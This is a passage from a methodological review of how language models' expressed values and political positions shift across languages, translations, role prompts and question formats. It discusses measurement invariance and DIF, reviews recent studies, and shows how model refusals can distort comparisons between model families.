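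The average can also hide differences between models. If scores rose by 1.6 for half of the models and did not change for the rest, the average shift would again be 0.8, but a translation fault would be a less likely explanation.

### The English–Spanish study of political tests

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) applied several of these controls to the Political Compass, a 62-statement online test that places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The study tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Mistral Large from the French company Mistral.

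Each model answered every statement four times in English, Spanish and French, at a temperature of 0.5. Each statement came in a fresh conversation, with no neutral option. Of 3,720 planned replies, 3,711 were usable, so refusals cannot explain the results. The researchers did not match the models on a trait before comparing their answers, so the study is not a DIF test.

On a typical economic statement, changing the answer from "agree" to "disagree" moves the total by 5 points. Eight points make one unit on the axis, so each such change moves the score by about 0.6 units. Three changes among the 18 economic statements can therefore move a model by almost two units. The social axis has 43 statements, and each change moves the score by about a quarter of a unit.

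The table shows the Spanish score minus the English score for three versions of the questionnaire. Positive values mean the model scored further right or more authoritarian in Spanish.

| Model and axis | Official version | New translation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, economic | +2.13* | +2.66* | −0.03 |
| GPT-3.5, social | +0.64 | +0.33 | −0.73 |
| GPT-4o, economic | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91* |
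| GPT-4o, social | −1.46* | −1.37* | −1.41 |
| GPT-5.2, economic | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 |
| GPT-5.2, social | −0.58 | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| Qwen-2.5, economic | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47* |
| Qwen-2.5, social | −0.41 | −0.32 | −1.26* |
| Mistral Large, economic | −1.72* | −1.19 | −1.56* |
| Mistral Large, social | −1.21* | −1.32* | −1.23* |

An asterisk marks a shift whose 95% interval from item resampling excludes zero. For the economic axis, the researchers drew 18 of the economic statements at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the shift. They did this 10,000 times. For Mistral Large's official economic shift of −1.72, the interval ran from −2.94 to −0.66.

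The researchers point out that the Political Compass is a fixed set of statements, so the interval shows how much a shift depends on particular statements, not how large the ordinary sampling error is. An interval that excludes zero suggests that the shift does not rest on one or two statements. Impact would produce this result, but so would a bias shared by many items.

With the official questionnaires, GPT-3.5 moved right in Spanish and Mistral Large moved left. The largest shift was GPT-3.5's move of 4.78 units to the right in French, equivalent to about seven of the 18 economic statements changing sides. A fault in the translated questionnaire should have moved most models in the same direction, so it is unlikely to explain these differences.

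The translation exercise supports this. The researchers used DeepL, a machine translation system, to translate the English questionnaire into Spanish and French again. Across all three language pairs, 13 shifts had a 90% interval that excluded zero under the official versions. Under the new translations, 12 of them kept their sign and still had an interval that excluded zero. However, DeepL reproduced seven of the 62 official Spanish statements exactly, so the exercise did not test different wording for those.

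The Spanish–English shifts under the two translations correlated at 0.94 on the economic axis and 0.96 on the social axis. Both sets of shifts subtract the same English answers, so chance variation in those answers appears in both and somewhat inflates the correlations. With only five models, one extreme case can also have a large effect. Leaving out GPT-3.5 lowers the economic correlation to 0.79, although the social one barely changes, at 0.97.

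Before looking at any answers, the researchers also checked all 62 official Spanish statements for changes in meaning. They flagged ten, or 16% of the test. Those ten produced 17% of the total movement on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis, so they seem to have contributed little more than their share. Leaving them out did not reverse any of the Spanish–English shifts whose intervals excluded zero.

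The results held up less well when the questionnaires were paraphrased. DeepL translated each questionnaire into German and back, which changed 53 of the English statements and 57 of the Spanish ones. GPT-3.5's rightward shift in Spanish disappeared, while Qwen-2.5, which had not moved on the economic axis before, moved left by 1.47 units. Much of this may have come from changes to the English questionnaire, since rewording it moved four of the models right by 0.9 to 2.5 units, as much as many of the shifts between languages.

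A round trip through German can change a statement's meaning as well as its wording, and the researchers collected the paraphrased answers in separate sessions, so they do not attribute these shifts to wording alone. Several paraphrases per language would have shown whether the original English questionnaire or the reworded one is the outlier, but each language had only one.

### Individual statements and a second test

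Shifts in a total score do not show which items moved. *Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026), an April version of the study, reported the Spanish–English shift for each item, averaged over six prompts and three runs at temperature 0. One prompt was neutral, and the other five assigned an Argentine political identity.

GPT-5.2's economic score rose by 0.32 units in Spanish. Statement 18 contributed 0.36, and the other 17 statements nearly cancelled each other out. A bad translation probably isn't the cause, even though the shift comes almost entirely from one statement. A bad translation should have moved most of the models, but statement 18 moved each of the other four by no more than 0.07 units.

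Statement 39 looks more like a translation fault. All five models moved right on it, including GPT-4o, whose overall economic score moved left. But the movements were small, at 0.01 to 0.13 units, and the agreement could be chance. If each model were equally likely to move either way, all five would agree on about one statement in 16, or about one on average in an 18-item axis.

The researchers also replaced the Political Compass with another online test, the Political Coordinates Test from IDRlabs. If a model's economic values really differ in Spanish, both tests should show the difference. GPT-3.5's rightward shift did not appear in the new test. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large all moved left in Spanish, but of these three, only Mistral Large had also done so on the official Political Compass. The IDRlabs test has no official weights, so in the April version the researchers devised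 their own scoring, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Mistral Large's move to the left in Spanish is therefore the best candidate for a real difference in expressed values, but it depended on the prompt. In the April version, the shift was −1.75 units with the neutral prompt but +1.25 when the model answered as a supporter of Argentina's centrist Radical party.

Language also changed how the models compared with each other. On the official questionnaires, between four and five of the ten pairs of models swapped places when Levy Yeyati and colleagues switched from English to Spanish or French. Two unrelated rankings would differ on five pairs on average, so the English ranking was a poor guide to the others. However, some models were almost level in English. GPT-4o and Mistral Large, for example, were only 0.06 units apart on the social axis. Three swaps on the economic axis and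 three on the social axis appeared under both Spanish translations, and all three economic swaps involved Mistral Large.

Other political questionnaires have given more stable results. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Weeber and colleagues, who put 239 statements from voting advice websites to six models in five Western European languages. The study found significant differences between languages on only a few policy issues, including environmental protection. However, Weeber and colleagues had chosen the six from 15 models because their answers were robust, and models that react strongly to wording may also react more to language.

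### The Multilingual European Value Survey

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, used human translations instead of machine ones. To build the Multilingual European Value Survey, they matched 142 questions from the European Values Study, a long-running survey of public attitudes, across Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

They then tested 24 of the questions, all with five-point scales. To choose the models, the researchers first put ten questions to more than 30 open ones. Most answered too inconsistently to be useful, so the researchers kept the seven whose most common answer made up more than 40% of their replies on average. These were versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Nemo, all well behind current systems.

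Each model received every question in 5,760 forms, combining the eight languages, all 120 orders of the answers, two kinds of answer label and three ways of ending the prompt. The researchers recorded which option the model gave the highest probability.

To measure the effect of language, they grouped the answers into agree, neutral and disagree. They then calculated how much knowing the language reduced the uncertainty about a model's answer, a quantity called mutual information. It is zero bits if language makes no difference and can reach 1.58 bits with three possible answers. The table gives averages over the seven models for the four questions with the highest mutual information and the three with the lowest. The last column shows the reduction as a share of the total uncertainty.

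| Statement | Total uncertainty (bits) | Reduction from knowing the language (bits) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| You need a job to develop your talents fully | 1.31 | 0.56 | 43% |
| Caring for a seriously ill parent is mainly the adult child's duty | 1.24 | 0.43 | 35% |
| Work should always come first, even if it means less spare time | 1.34 | 0.39 | 29% |
| Having children is a duty to society | 1.36 | 0.38 | 28% |
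| Homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples | 0.54 | 0.15 | 28% |
| I would give part of my income to prevent pollution | 0.46 | 0.14 | 30% |
| Men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce | 0.32 | 0.12 | 38% |

Answers varied most by language on questions about work and family duties. On the question about men's right to jobs, by contrast, each of the seven models' most common answer was "disagree" in all eight languages. Labat and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the models' answers on discrimination and the environment consistent across languages, while answers on other topics can still vary.

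The last column makes this contrast less clear. When a model nearly always disagrees with an item, there is little uncertainty for language to reduce. As a share of that uncertainty, language mattered about as much for men's right to jobs as for the care of parents. The models are probably far from the locations of items they nearly always disagree with, so even a large shift in location would hardly change their answers. An item with a low value in bits can therefore still have DIF.

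Two of the five statements about work are in the table. The other three, such as "Work is a duty towards society", had values of only 0.23 to 0.27 bits. If the shifts arose only because the models valued work more in some languages, all five should have varied to a similar degree. The wording or narrower topic of the two in the table may matter more.

The study cannot determine whether DIF between languages comes from a translation fault or a different value, because it used one translation per language and no paraphrases. Some translations also change the content on purpose. The British questionnaire has an item on whether employers should prefer British people to immigrants, and other countries' versions name their own nationals. In addition, the original collection of questionnaires paired some questions with the wrong translation. The researchers corrected these pairs partly by automatic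 matching, and any remaining mismatch would look exactly like DIF.

### Human data as a check

Many value questions given to language models were written for people, and survey researchers have tested some of them for measurement invariance across countries. *Bringing Values Back In* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) tested the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire on nearly 40,000 people in 20 countries. Each item describes a person, such as someone who values creativity, and respondents say how similar they are to that person.

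The researchers used factor analysis to test three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last. Configural invariance requires the same items to measure the same values in every country. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. The questionnaire met the configural and metric requirements in all 20 countries, but scalar invariance held only within some subsets of countries. Researchers could therefore study how values relate to political attitudes in all 20 countries, but could compare the average importance of a value only within those subsets.

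The same limit applies to comparing a language model's average scores in Spanish and English. The survey had followed established translation procedures, so careful translation evidently does not guarantee scalar invariance.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reports that Alemán and Woods (2016) found that the World Values Survey's measures of value orientation lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. In other countries, the same items may not measure the same value, which makes even comparisons of how values relate to each other doubtful.

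Researchers can also use human answers to test whether a model takes on the values of the people who speak a language. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini whether acts such as tax cheating, abortion and divorce can be justified. They used items from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, in the languages the surveys had used in each country, and ran every item ten times.

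The model's answers varied by language, but the similarities between languages did not clearly follow language families. Its answers matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. It condemned nearly all cheating and bribery in every language, although the human populations differed in their answers. This is evidence against the idea that models simply adopt the values of a language's speakers. A model could still express different values in different languages, for example by favouring authority more in Spanish without resembling Spanish speakers. Vicario and colleagues tested only one model and did not try alternative translations.

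An item that fails an invariance test among people is also suspect for models, because a bad translation would probably mislead both. But people in different countries differ in more than language, so an item can fail between Spain and Argentina even if both use the same Spanish wording. A question about avoiding a fare on public transport may mean something else where few people use buses, and respondents in some countries may avoid the ends of any scale. These differences need not affect a model that reads the same question in two languages.

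Conversely, an item may work well among people but fail for models, whose answers can correlate for different reasons. Meyer and colleagues, for example, found that response bias accounted for most of the variation between models on personality items that work well for people.

The researcher should therefore send items that failed with human respondents to the bilingual reviewers first and keep them out of the anchor set. The researcher should remove such an item only if it also fails with the models across several translations.

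## Comparing framings: cultural perspective, role and question form

A translation should leave the question unchanged, but some framings are meant to change it. If a researcher replaces "Indicate how far you agree" with "State how much you agree", a model's position on the value trait should not change. If the researcher adds "Answer as a typical Iranian", the item now measures the model's view of what Iranians believe. Suppose a model's own position is θ = 0 and it places Iranians at θ = 1. Its endorsement rate on the authority item then rises from 50% to 82% because it is following the instruction. An analyst who expected no change would mistake this rise for bias caused by the framing.

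Accurate role-play can also shift a model's answers more on some items than on others, because real populations differ more on some questions. Surveys of people are then the standard for judging a shift.

Even rewording an instruction can change how language models rank against each other. Mizrahi and colleagues, whose results *GYROval* cites, ranked models on 25 benchmark tasks under differently worded prompts. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when many rankings have nothing in common. W was below 0.55 on 10 tasks. On 15 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases produced negatively correlated rankings.

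### Cultural perspective and language

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 items to ten models, all since superseded. Of these items, 24 came from Hofstede's Values Survey Module, which grew out of research on the employees of a multinational company, and 39 came from the World Values Survey. The study paired 11 languages with 11 countries and used four kinds of prompt. Three were in the local language and asked for an answer with no perspective specified, as "a human", or as a person from the country. The fourth was in English and also named the nationality. Each model answered every version of an item 12 times.

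Prompts that gave no perspective were not a neutral baseline, because the models switched between answering as people and as AI systems. GPT-4 rated the importance of leisure as either 1 (very important) or 4 (not at all important), explaining the 4 by saying that an AI needs no leisure time. The midpoint of those answers, 2.5, is a position GPT-4 never took. It also gave a valid answer only 55% of the time without a perspective, compared with 96% when an English prompt named a nationality. The researchers therefore excluded the prompts without a perspective from their analysis of values.

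The table compares the other three prompts. Variation is the standard deviation of the answers across countries divided by their mean, averaged over items and models. The correlations measure how closely differences between countries in the models' answers followed those between real populations.

| Prompt | Variation, Hofstede | Variation, World Values Survey | Correlation with people, Hofstede | Correlation with people, World Values Survey |
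|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, named nationality | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, named nationality | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Changing the language changed the answers about as much as naming a nationality did. But the changes from language had little relation to how people in those countries differ, and adding the local language to a named nationality made the match worse. With only 11 countries, a single correlation must exceed 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level, so the figures for individual items are unreliable. The ranking of the three prompts is more convincing because it was the same for all ten models on both sets of questions.

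The role-play worked much better for some countries than for others, which the averages don't show. The researchers also compared the models' answers for each country with those of real populations on 23 World Values Survey items. When the models answered in Arabic as "a human", their answers correlated at 0.26 with those of Egyptians and 0.69 with those of Germans. When they answered in English as Egyptians, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.39, so the instruction moved them towards the right population. The instruction didn't help for India. The correlations were 0.25 with Indians and 0.67 with Germans in Hindi, and 0.20 and 0.67 when the models answered in English as Indians.

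Role-play also reproduced the variation across countries better on some items than on others. On the importance of religion, this variation was 0.37 among people and 0.41 among models given an English prompt and a named nationality. On whether abortion can be justified, it was 0.45 among people and 0.18 among models, and on whether homosexuality can be justified, it was 0.59 among people and 0.29 among models. Developers may have trained their models to give similar answers on these topics whatever role a user assigns. Part of the gap may also come from the measure, which divides by the mean and so gives a smaller figure when ratings are high. The models rated homosexuality as highly justifiable in most settings.

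The study compares answers without matching models on a trait, so it is not a DIF test. A DIF test between two nationalities would probably flag the abortion item, because its answers shift less than those to the religion item. The smaller shift would be a fault in an instrument that measures how well models represent other cultures, but it would not matter in one that measures the values models express as themselves, which has no reason to name a nationality.

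### Decision roles

A framing can also change what the model does in a situation without changing its identity. Every GYROval item describes a situation and offers two defensible options. The researchers crossed seven themes, such as family and work, with eight facets of value and four decision roles, giving 224 cells. Depending on the role, the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges what someone else has done.

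The score is the share of choices that favour emancipation over obedience or the secular over the sacred. Pooled over both axes and all twenty models, it was 0.573 when models acted as agents, 0.619 when they chose on someone's behalf, 0.669 when they advised and 0.797 when they judged others.

This pattern can be consistent. A person can think that an employee was entitled to defy a manager and still refuse to send the defiant email on the employee's behalf. Judging and acting may draw on different values, such as tolerance when judging and caution when acting. GYROval has no human data, so nobody knows whether people would show the same gap on these items.

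The comparison uses a different scenario in each cell, so the gap between judging and acting partly reflects which situations the item writers chose for each role. Pooling twenty models does not remove this error, because they all answered the same scenarios. GYROval's fixed option order would also distort the comparison if a preference for second options were stronger in some roles than in others.

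Chance differences between scenarios matter even more for individual models. GYROval measures a model's sensitivity to role as the gap between its highest and lowest role averages, and each average is taken over 28 scenarios per axis. If a model makes the counted choice in two thirds of scenarios and does not react to role, each of its averages has a standard error of about 0.47/√28, or 0.09, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest of four such averages is about 0.18. Matching the roles on theme and facet probably makes this chance gap somewhat smaller.

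The median gaps in the panel were 0.349 on the emancipative axis and 0.289 on the sacred–secular axis, so most models probably react to role. But the claimed 6.5-fold difference in sensitivity between models on the emancipative axis is the ratio of GigaChat 2 Max's gap (0.461) to DeepSeek v3.2's (0.071). DeepSeek's gap is well below what chance alone would usually produce, so the ratio probably exaggerates the difference.

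A cleaner test would put the same scenario into all four roles. Suppose an adult son wants to move out against his parents' wishes. The model could advise him, complete the rental application as his agent, decide for him, or judge the decision after he has left. Any change in its choices would come from the role or from the few words that state it.

### Why stable rankings can hide unstable items

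GYROval mainly tests whether the models keep the same order when the framing changes. Across the four roles, Kendall's W was 0.740 on the emancipative axis and 0.510 on the sacred–secular axis. Four unrelated rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average, so the orders clearly agree better than chance. The average correlations between pairs of rankings are 0.653 and 0.347, respectively.

Perfect agreement is impossible because each role has different scenarios. To estimate the correlations expected if role did not affect the order of the models, the researchers shuffled matched scenarios among the roles 800 times. The shuffled correlations averaged 0.798 and 0.559. The observed values fell below nearly all of the shuffled ones, so role changes the order of the models more than the choice of scenarios can explain.

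One of the largest changes was that of T-lite, a Russian model, which ranked between 19th and 4th on the emancipative axis depending on the role. A single jump of this size has little effect on overall agreement. If one of twenty models rises from 19th to 4th and the others keep their order, 15 models each drop one place. The squared changes in rank add up to 15² + 15, or 240, and Spearman's rank correlation is

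1 − 6 × 240 / (20 × (20² − 1)) = 0.82

Models near the ends of the ranking tend to change places less because few others have similar scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, came first or second in every role on both axes. Scores in the middle are close together, so a few changed answers can move a model many places.

Researchers can interpret similar levels of agreement in opposite ways. GYROval cites a 2026 study by Trhlik and colleagues that compared nine models' emotional tone and personality in five deployment contexts. The study found an average W of 0.66 and concluded that the order of the models depends on context. GYROval reports values on either side of 0.66 but concludes that the order is preserved. Trhlik and colleagues compared their result with perfect agreement, while GYROval compared its values with chance. The models in the Trhlik study were also much closer together, so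 small changes could reorder them. Agreement above chance is a low standard for anyone choosing between two particular models.

Even a perfectly stable ranking would not rule out DIF between framings. If a role makes one scenario easier to endorse for every model, all the scores rise and the order stays the same. If one model family reacts to a single scenario, the effect is too small to see in a ranking, because one changed scenario out of 224 moves a model's pooled score by 0.0045, while neighbouring models are on average about 0.015 apart.

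In the Russian version of GYROval, ten of the eleven models moved towards emancipation and seven towards the secular pole. Ignoring direction, the average shifts were 0.029 and 0.036 respectively, and the largest shift was 0.071, for DeepSeek v3.2. The model rankings in the two languages correlated at 0.901 on the emancipative axis and 0.791 on the sacred–secular axis. When the researchers treated each scenario as one observation, none of the 22 shifts was significant after correction for multiple testing.

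A shift of 0.029 on a 112-item axis is a net change of about three scenarios. Three choices could have changed in the same direction, or 15 could have changed one way and 12 the other. The paired test used in GYROval tests for a net direction, and a 15-to-12 split would give a p-value of about 0.70. The language could therefore change the choice in nearly a quarter of the scenarios without producing a significant result.

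Two other changes had little effect on the choices. Sampling at the vendors' recommended temperatures instead of 0 left the rankings almost identical, with correlations of 0.966 and 0.989. When five models answered with reasoning switched on, 90–97% of their choices stayed the same.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers (Didenko and colleagues, 2025) found much larger effects of language. It asked six models for one-off choices about attitudes, based on Hofstede's dimensions, in five languages. A model's answers in different languages often differed more than the answers of different models in one language. GYROval suggests that concrete scenarios made its results more stable. This is plausible, but the newer study also changed the theory, the items and most of the models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the question's form.

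### Self-report questions and concrete scenarios

Most value questionnaires, including the Portrait Values Questionnaire, ask respondents to describe themselves. Researchers can instead present a situation and see which response the model favours.

Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, built a set of such items from 104 real requests for help or advice, taken from chatbot conversations, Reddit and a newspaper advice column. GPT-4o wrote five different responses to each request. The researchers asked 681 people to rate how similar the responses were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each response. The participants also completed the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. The researchers linked a response to a value, such as benevolence, if people's ratings of the response correlated with their scores on that value at more than 0.3 in either direction, with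 a p-value below 0.05.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared the Value Portrait items with standard questionnaires on values and personality. They gave models each item with the definition of a trait and asked whether the item measured that trait. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the correct matches and makes few false ones. Average F1 was between 0.69 and 0.83 on the standard questionnaires and 0.09 on Value Portrait.

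A model that recognises a benevolence item can answer every such item in the same agreeable way, regardless of how it behaves in other contexts. The answers of the eight open-weight models fit this explanation. On the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, the value an item was meant to measure explained 53% of the variation in a model's answers, compared with 23% expected by chance. When the researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to the Value Portrait responses as its own reply, the intended value explained about 4% of the variation, no more than expected by chance.

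To test whether obvious wording causes the consistency, Song and colleagues rewrote 84 items to hide their purpose. For example, they replaced "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On the personality questionnaire, the share of variation explained by the intended trait fell from 49% to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. On the values questionnaire it fell only from 53% to 43%, with a drop in only five models (p = 0.078). The evidence that obvious wording causes the consistency is therefore good for personality items but only suggestive for value items.

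Obvious wording could also create differences between model families. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Tuning raised the share explained by the intended value from 42% to 61% on the original value items, but left it at 45% on the rewritten ones. The effect was smaller on the rewritten items for all four models (p = 0.0625, the lowest value a one-sided test on four pairs can reach). If the result holds, families with different tuning may differ on an obvious item because they react differently to its wording.

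Another possible explanation for the low scores on Value Portrait is that many of its links between responses and values are wrong. Linking 520 responses to ten values takes 5,200 tests. With 46 raters, a correlation of at least 0.3 in either direction occurs by chance about 4% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 220 links. Han and colleagues found 549, so up to two fifths may be false, and no model could recognise a value that a response does not measure. Chance can't explain all the links, because they predicted the ratings of people whom Song and colleagues had left out when estimating them. But the intended value explained only 8% of the variation in those people's ratings, compared with 2% expected by chance.

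The probability measure adds noise of its own. It sums the log probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so longer responses get lower scores. If each token contributes −1 on average, 20 extra tokens lower the score by 20, while a value that makes a response three times as likely raises it by only 1.1. Song and colleagues also averaged the score per token, and the two methods of measuring values still disagreed significantly. But dividing by length shrinks the value's effect too, and differences in style between responses could still hide it.

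### Do the two forms measure one trait?

Song and colleagues ranked ten values for each model by each method. The rankings from the long and short values questionnaires correlated at 0.74 on average. The rankings from response probabilities correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only 0.31 and 0.28.

Measurement error accounts for some of this gap. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both methods had a reliability of 0.74, a correlation of 0.31 would become 0.42. If the probability method's reliability were only 0.3, the corrected correlation would be 0.66. The two forms probably overlap only partly, but the amount of overlap is uncertain because the probability method's reliability is hard to estimate.

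People's questionnaire scores do predict which responses they identify with. But people gave ratings in both tasks, while the models rated statements in one and assigned probabilities to replies in the other. The models' two tasks therefore differ in both the content of the items and the way of answering.

In their own use of Value Portrait, Han and colleagues change only the content. The models still give self-reports, but about concrete cases, by rating how similar each response is to their "own thoughts". In this format, 44 models favoured benevolence and gave low priority to power, much as models do on ordinary questionnaires. When Song and colleagues switched to probabilities, power ranked higher than on the 40-item questionnaire in all eight models. This suggests that the way of answering may matter more than the content, although the two studies used different models. A direct test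 would give the same models rated statements, rated scenarios and generated replies.

Other evidence points to a gap between ratings and generated text. STONIC, a 2026 study of open-weight models cited in GYROval, compared the value rankings from the 40-item questionnaire with those from models' free-text completions of situations. The median correlation within a model was 0.04.

The form of the question also affects whether role-play looks correct. Song and colleagues gave seven models eight demographic personas and compared the changes in the models' values with real group differences in the European Social Survey. They measured the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two patterns are the same and −1 when they are opposite. The average similarity was 0.60 when values were measured with the 40-item questionnaire and −0.03 when they were measured from response probabilities.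 For a right-wing persona, the questionnaire gave 0.70 and response probabilities gave −0.69. A researcher who checks a persona only with a questionnaire can therefore conclude that it works even though the model's replies do not follow it.

These results concern the order of values within each model. For a DIF study, the analyst needs to know whether models that score higher than others on authority statements also do so on authority scenarios, and eight models are too few to show this. With a larger panel, the analyst can fit one trait for statements and another for scenarios and estimate their correlation. If the correlation is close to 1, both forms can share a scale, and a statement or scenario that departs from that scale has DIF. If it is 0.5, each trait accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other, and matching models on a combined score would then make sound items look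 biased.

### A procedure for testing framings

Before collecting any answers, the analyst should list the framings under which the questionnaire has to give the same result. The list depends on the questionnaire's purpose. A questionnaire for comparing chatbots as advisers in several countries should give the same result under reworded instructions, reversed options and good translations, but it need not do so when the model plays an Iranian or acts as an agent. The list should come first because, once the answers are in, it is tempting to explain an awkward shift by deciding that the framing legitimately changed the question.

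The analyst then gives every item to the same language models in every framing and fits the hierarchical model already described for paired languages. Its three added terms are now the average shift under the framing (κ), each language model's departure from that average (u) and each item's departure from it (δ). Only δ, the item × framing effect, can indicate DIF.

| Framing | Shift across all items (κ or u) | Shift in one item (δ) |
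|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | A fault in the instrument | DIF |
| Named nationality | Expected, and surveys show the right size | DIF only if it departs from the human difference |
| Decision role, same scenario | A possible difference in values between roles | DIF, or a scenario that means something else in that role |
| Statement or scenario | Interpretable only if both measure one trait | Not testable, because the items differ |

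Suppose five authority items each have a discrimination of 1. Changing the nationality in the prompt from American to Iranian raises the log-odds of endorsement by 0.9, 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.1. Using the median shift of 0.9 as the anchor, the fifth item differs by −0.8 and looks faulty. If real Iranians and Americans also differ by about 0.9 on the first four items and 0.1 on the fifth, the models have answered correctly and the item should stay. But if a reworded instruction shifted the fifth item by −0.8 without changing the others, survey data could not justify that shift.

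A framing that changes the construct should be scored separately. The mean of GYROval's four role averages is 0.665, which fairly summarizes only a test with equal numbers of scenarios in each role. If three quarters of the scenarios involved judging other people and the rest were split evenly among the other roles, the same role averages would give an overall score of about 0.753. Publishing separate adviser and agent scores avoids this dependence on the mix of roles. It also lets the researcher drop an item from the agent scale if it has DIF there and keep it on the adviser scale.

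## Comparing model families when some models refuse to answer

A reworded prompt or a new role can also change whether a model answers. If one family refuses more often than another, and its refusals depend on what it would otherwise have answered, the remaining answers can show DIF even when both families hold the same values.

Suppose families A and B would each endorse the authority item 60 times in 100 and reject it 40 times if they always answered. A always answers, but B refuses half the time when it would have endorsed the item and a tenth of the time when it would have rejected it. B therefore gives 30 endorsements, 36 rejections and 34 refusals.

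B endorses the item in 30 of the 66 answers it gives, or 45%. The families now differ by 0.59 in log-odds, which would count as moderate DIF on the ETS scale if it were statistically significant. If the analyst counts refusals as non-endorsement, B's rate falls to 30% and the false gap widens to 1.25.

If B refuses with probability r₁ when it would have endorsed the item and r₀ when it would have rejected it, its log-odds of endorsement among answers shift by

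log((1 − r₁) / (1 − r₀))

In the example, the shift is log(0.5/0.9), or −0.59. It does not depend on the trait level, so refusal rates that are the same at every level produce uniform DIF. With a discrimination of 1.5, the item would look 0.39 harder for B to endorse.

The difference between r₁ and r₀ matters more than the overall refusal rate. If a family refuses 80% of the time regardless of what it would have answered, its refusals create no false gap, although its few answers give noisy estimates. A family that refuses a fifth of its endorsements and answers everything else has a refusal rate of only 12% but a false gap of 0.22.

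Asking again after each refusal does not help. Every attempt has the same chances of endorsement, rejection and refusal, so B's eventual answers still split 30 to 36. The answer probabilities of an open-weight model have the same problem, because refusal takes probability mostly from "agree". A majority vote makes the difference look larger, since A's majority endorses the item and B's rejects it.

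If B refuses in this way on all ten authority items, all ten fall to 45%, and a DIF test misses the bias because every item shares it. Reversed items reveal the bias only if B avoids agreeing with contentious statements in general, because that pattern looks like a response bias. If B instead avoids whichever answer favours authority, its results on forward and reversed items shift just as they would if its values were different.

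### How often recent models refuse

For their study of the European Social Survey, Wightman and colleagues put 53 questions to each of ten recent models 20 times in English. The share of refused or invalid replies ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias about international conflicts, found that full refusals ranged from 0% of replies for Mistral-Small-3.2 to 22.2% for Qwen3.5-122B.

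Closed models may refuse more than open-weight ones. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which tested how models adapt their political answers to biographies in the prompt, all three closed models refused more than 1% of these prompts at the first attempt. All the open-weight models except two generations of Llama stayed below 1%.

Refusal rates can differ greatly between models from the same developer. In *Poli-Bias*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused 21.1% of the prompts, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B refused only 0.7%. A 2026 forum post, *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, asked four models from OpenAI and Anthropic to score topics such as religion, abortion and democracy from 0 to 100 for their importance and benefit to society, in four languages with 20 samples per language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in Hindi, which no other combination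 of model and language did. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the same Hindi prompt.

Those 20 refusals came from repeated runs of one translated prompt, and a single word in the translation may have triggered them. In the other languages, Sonnet 4.6 gave nearly every topic a score of about 60 to 70. A model can avoid taking a position without refusing, and counting refusals does not detect this.

Refusal can also depend on how much information the prompt contains. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked nine models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums, using the official booklets in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time with only a short German summary, 54% with the short summary in Romansh, and 13% with the full text. Grok 4.20 showed the opposite pattern, refusing less than 9% of the time with short summaries but 50–73% with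 longer French texts.

Some of Grok's refusals may have been answers in the wrong format. The prompt asked for a single word, and Barmettler coded ambiguous or multi-paragraph replies as refusals. Longer source texts could well lead a model to write longer replies.

### Finding the refusals

Small details of how replies are coded can change the apparent difference between groups. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about social situations, such as working with the person, and another asked what action to take on matters such as housing assistance. Each set produced 360 replies.

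Only Llama 3.1 refused. It refused 43 of 60 social prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. For prompts about actions, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

The researchers searched for phrases such as "I can't" and also treated any reply shorter than 50 characters as a refusal. Their original search recognised only straight apostrophes, so it missed 20 refusals about North Koreans that used curly ones. Counting these as answers cut the ratio between the groups on the action prompts from 1.76 to 1.15. Four of the 67 social replies that the search removed were not refusals.

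A list of English phrases would miss refusals in other languages, and a minimum length of 50 characters would discard every one-word answer. If such errors are more frequent in some model families than in others, the difference can look like DIF, so the analyst needs to check a sample by hand for each family and language.

### The range of possible answers

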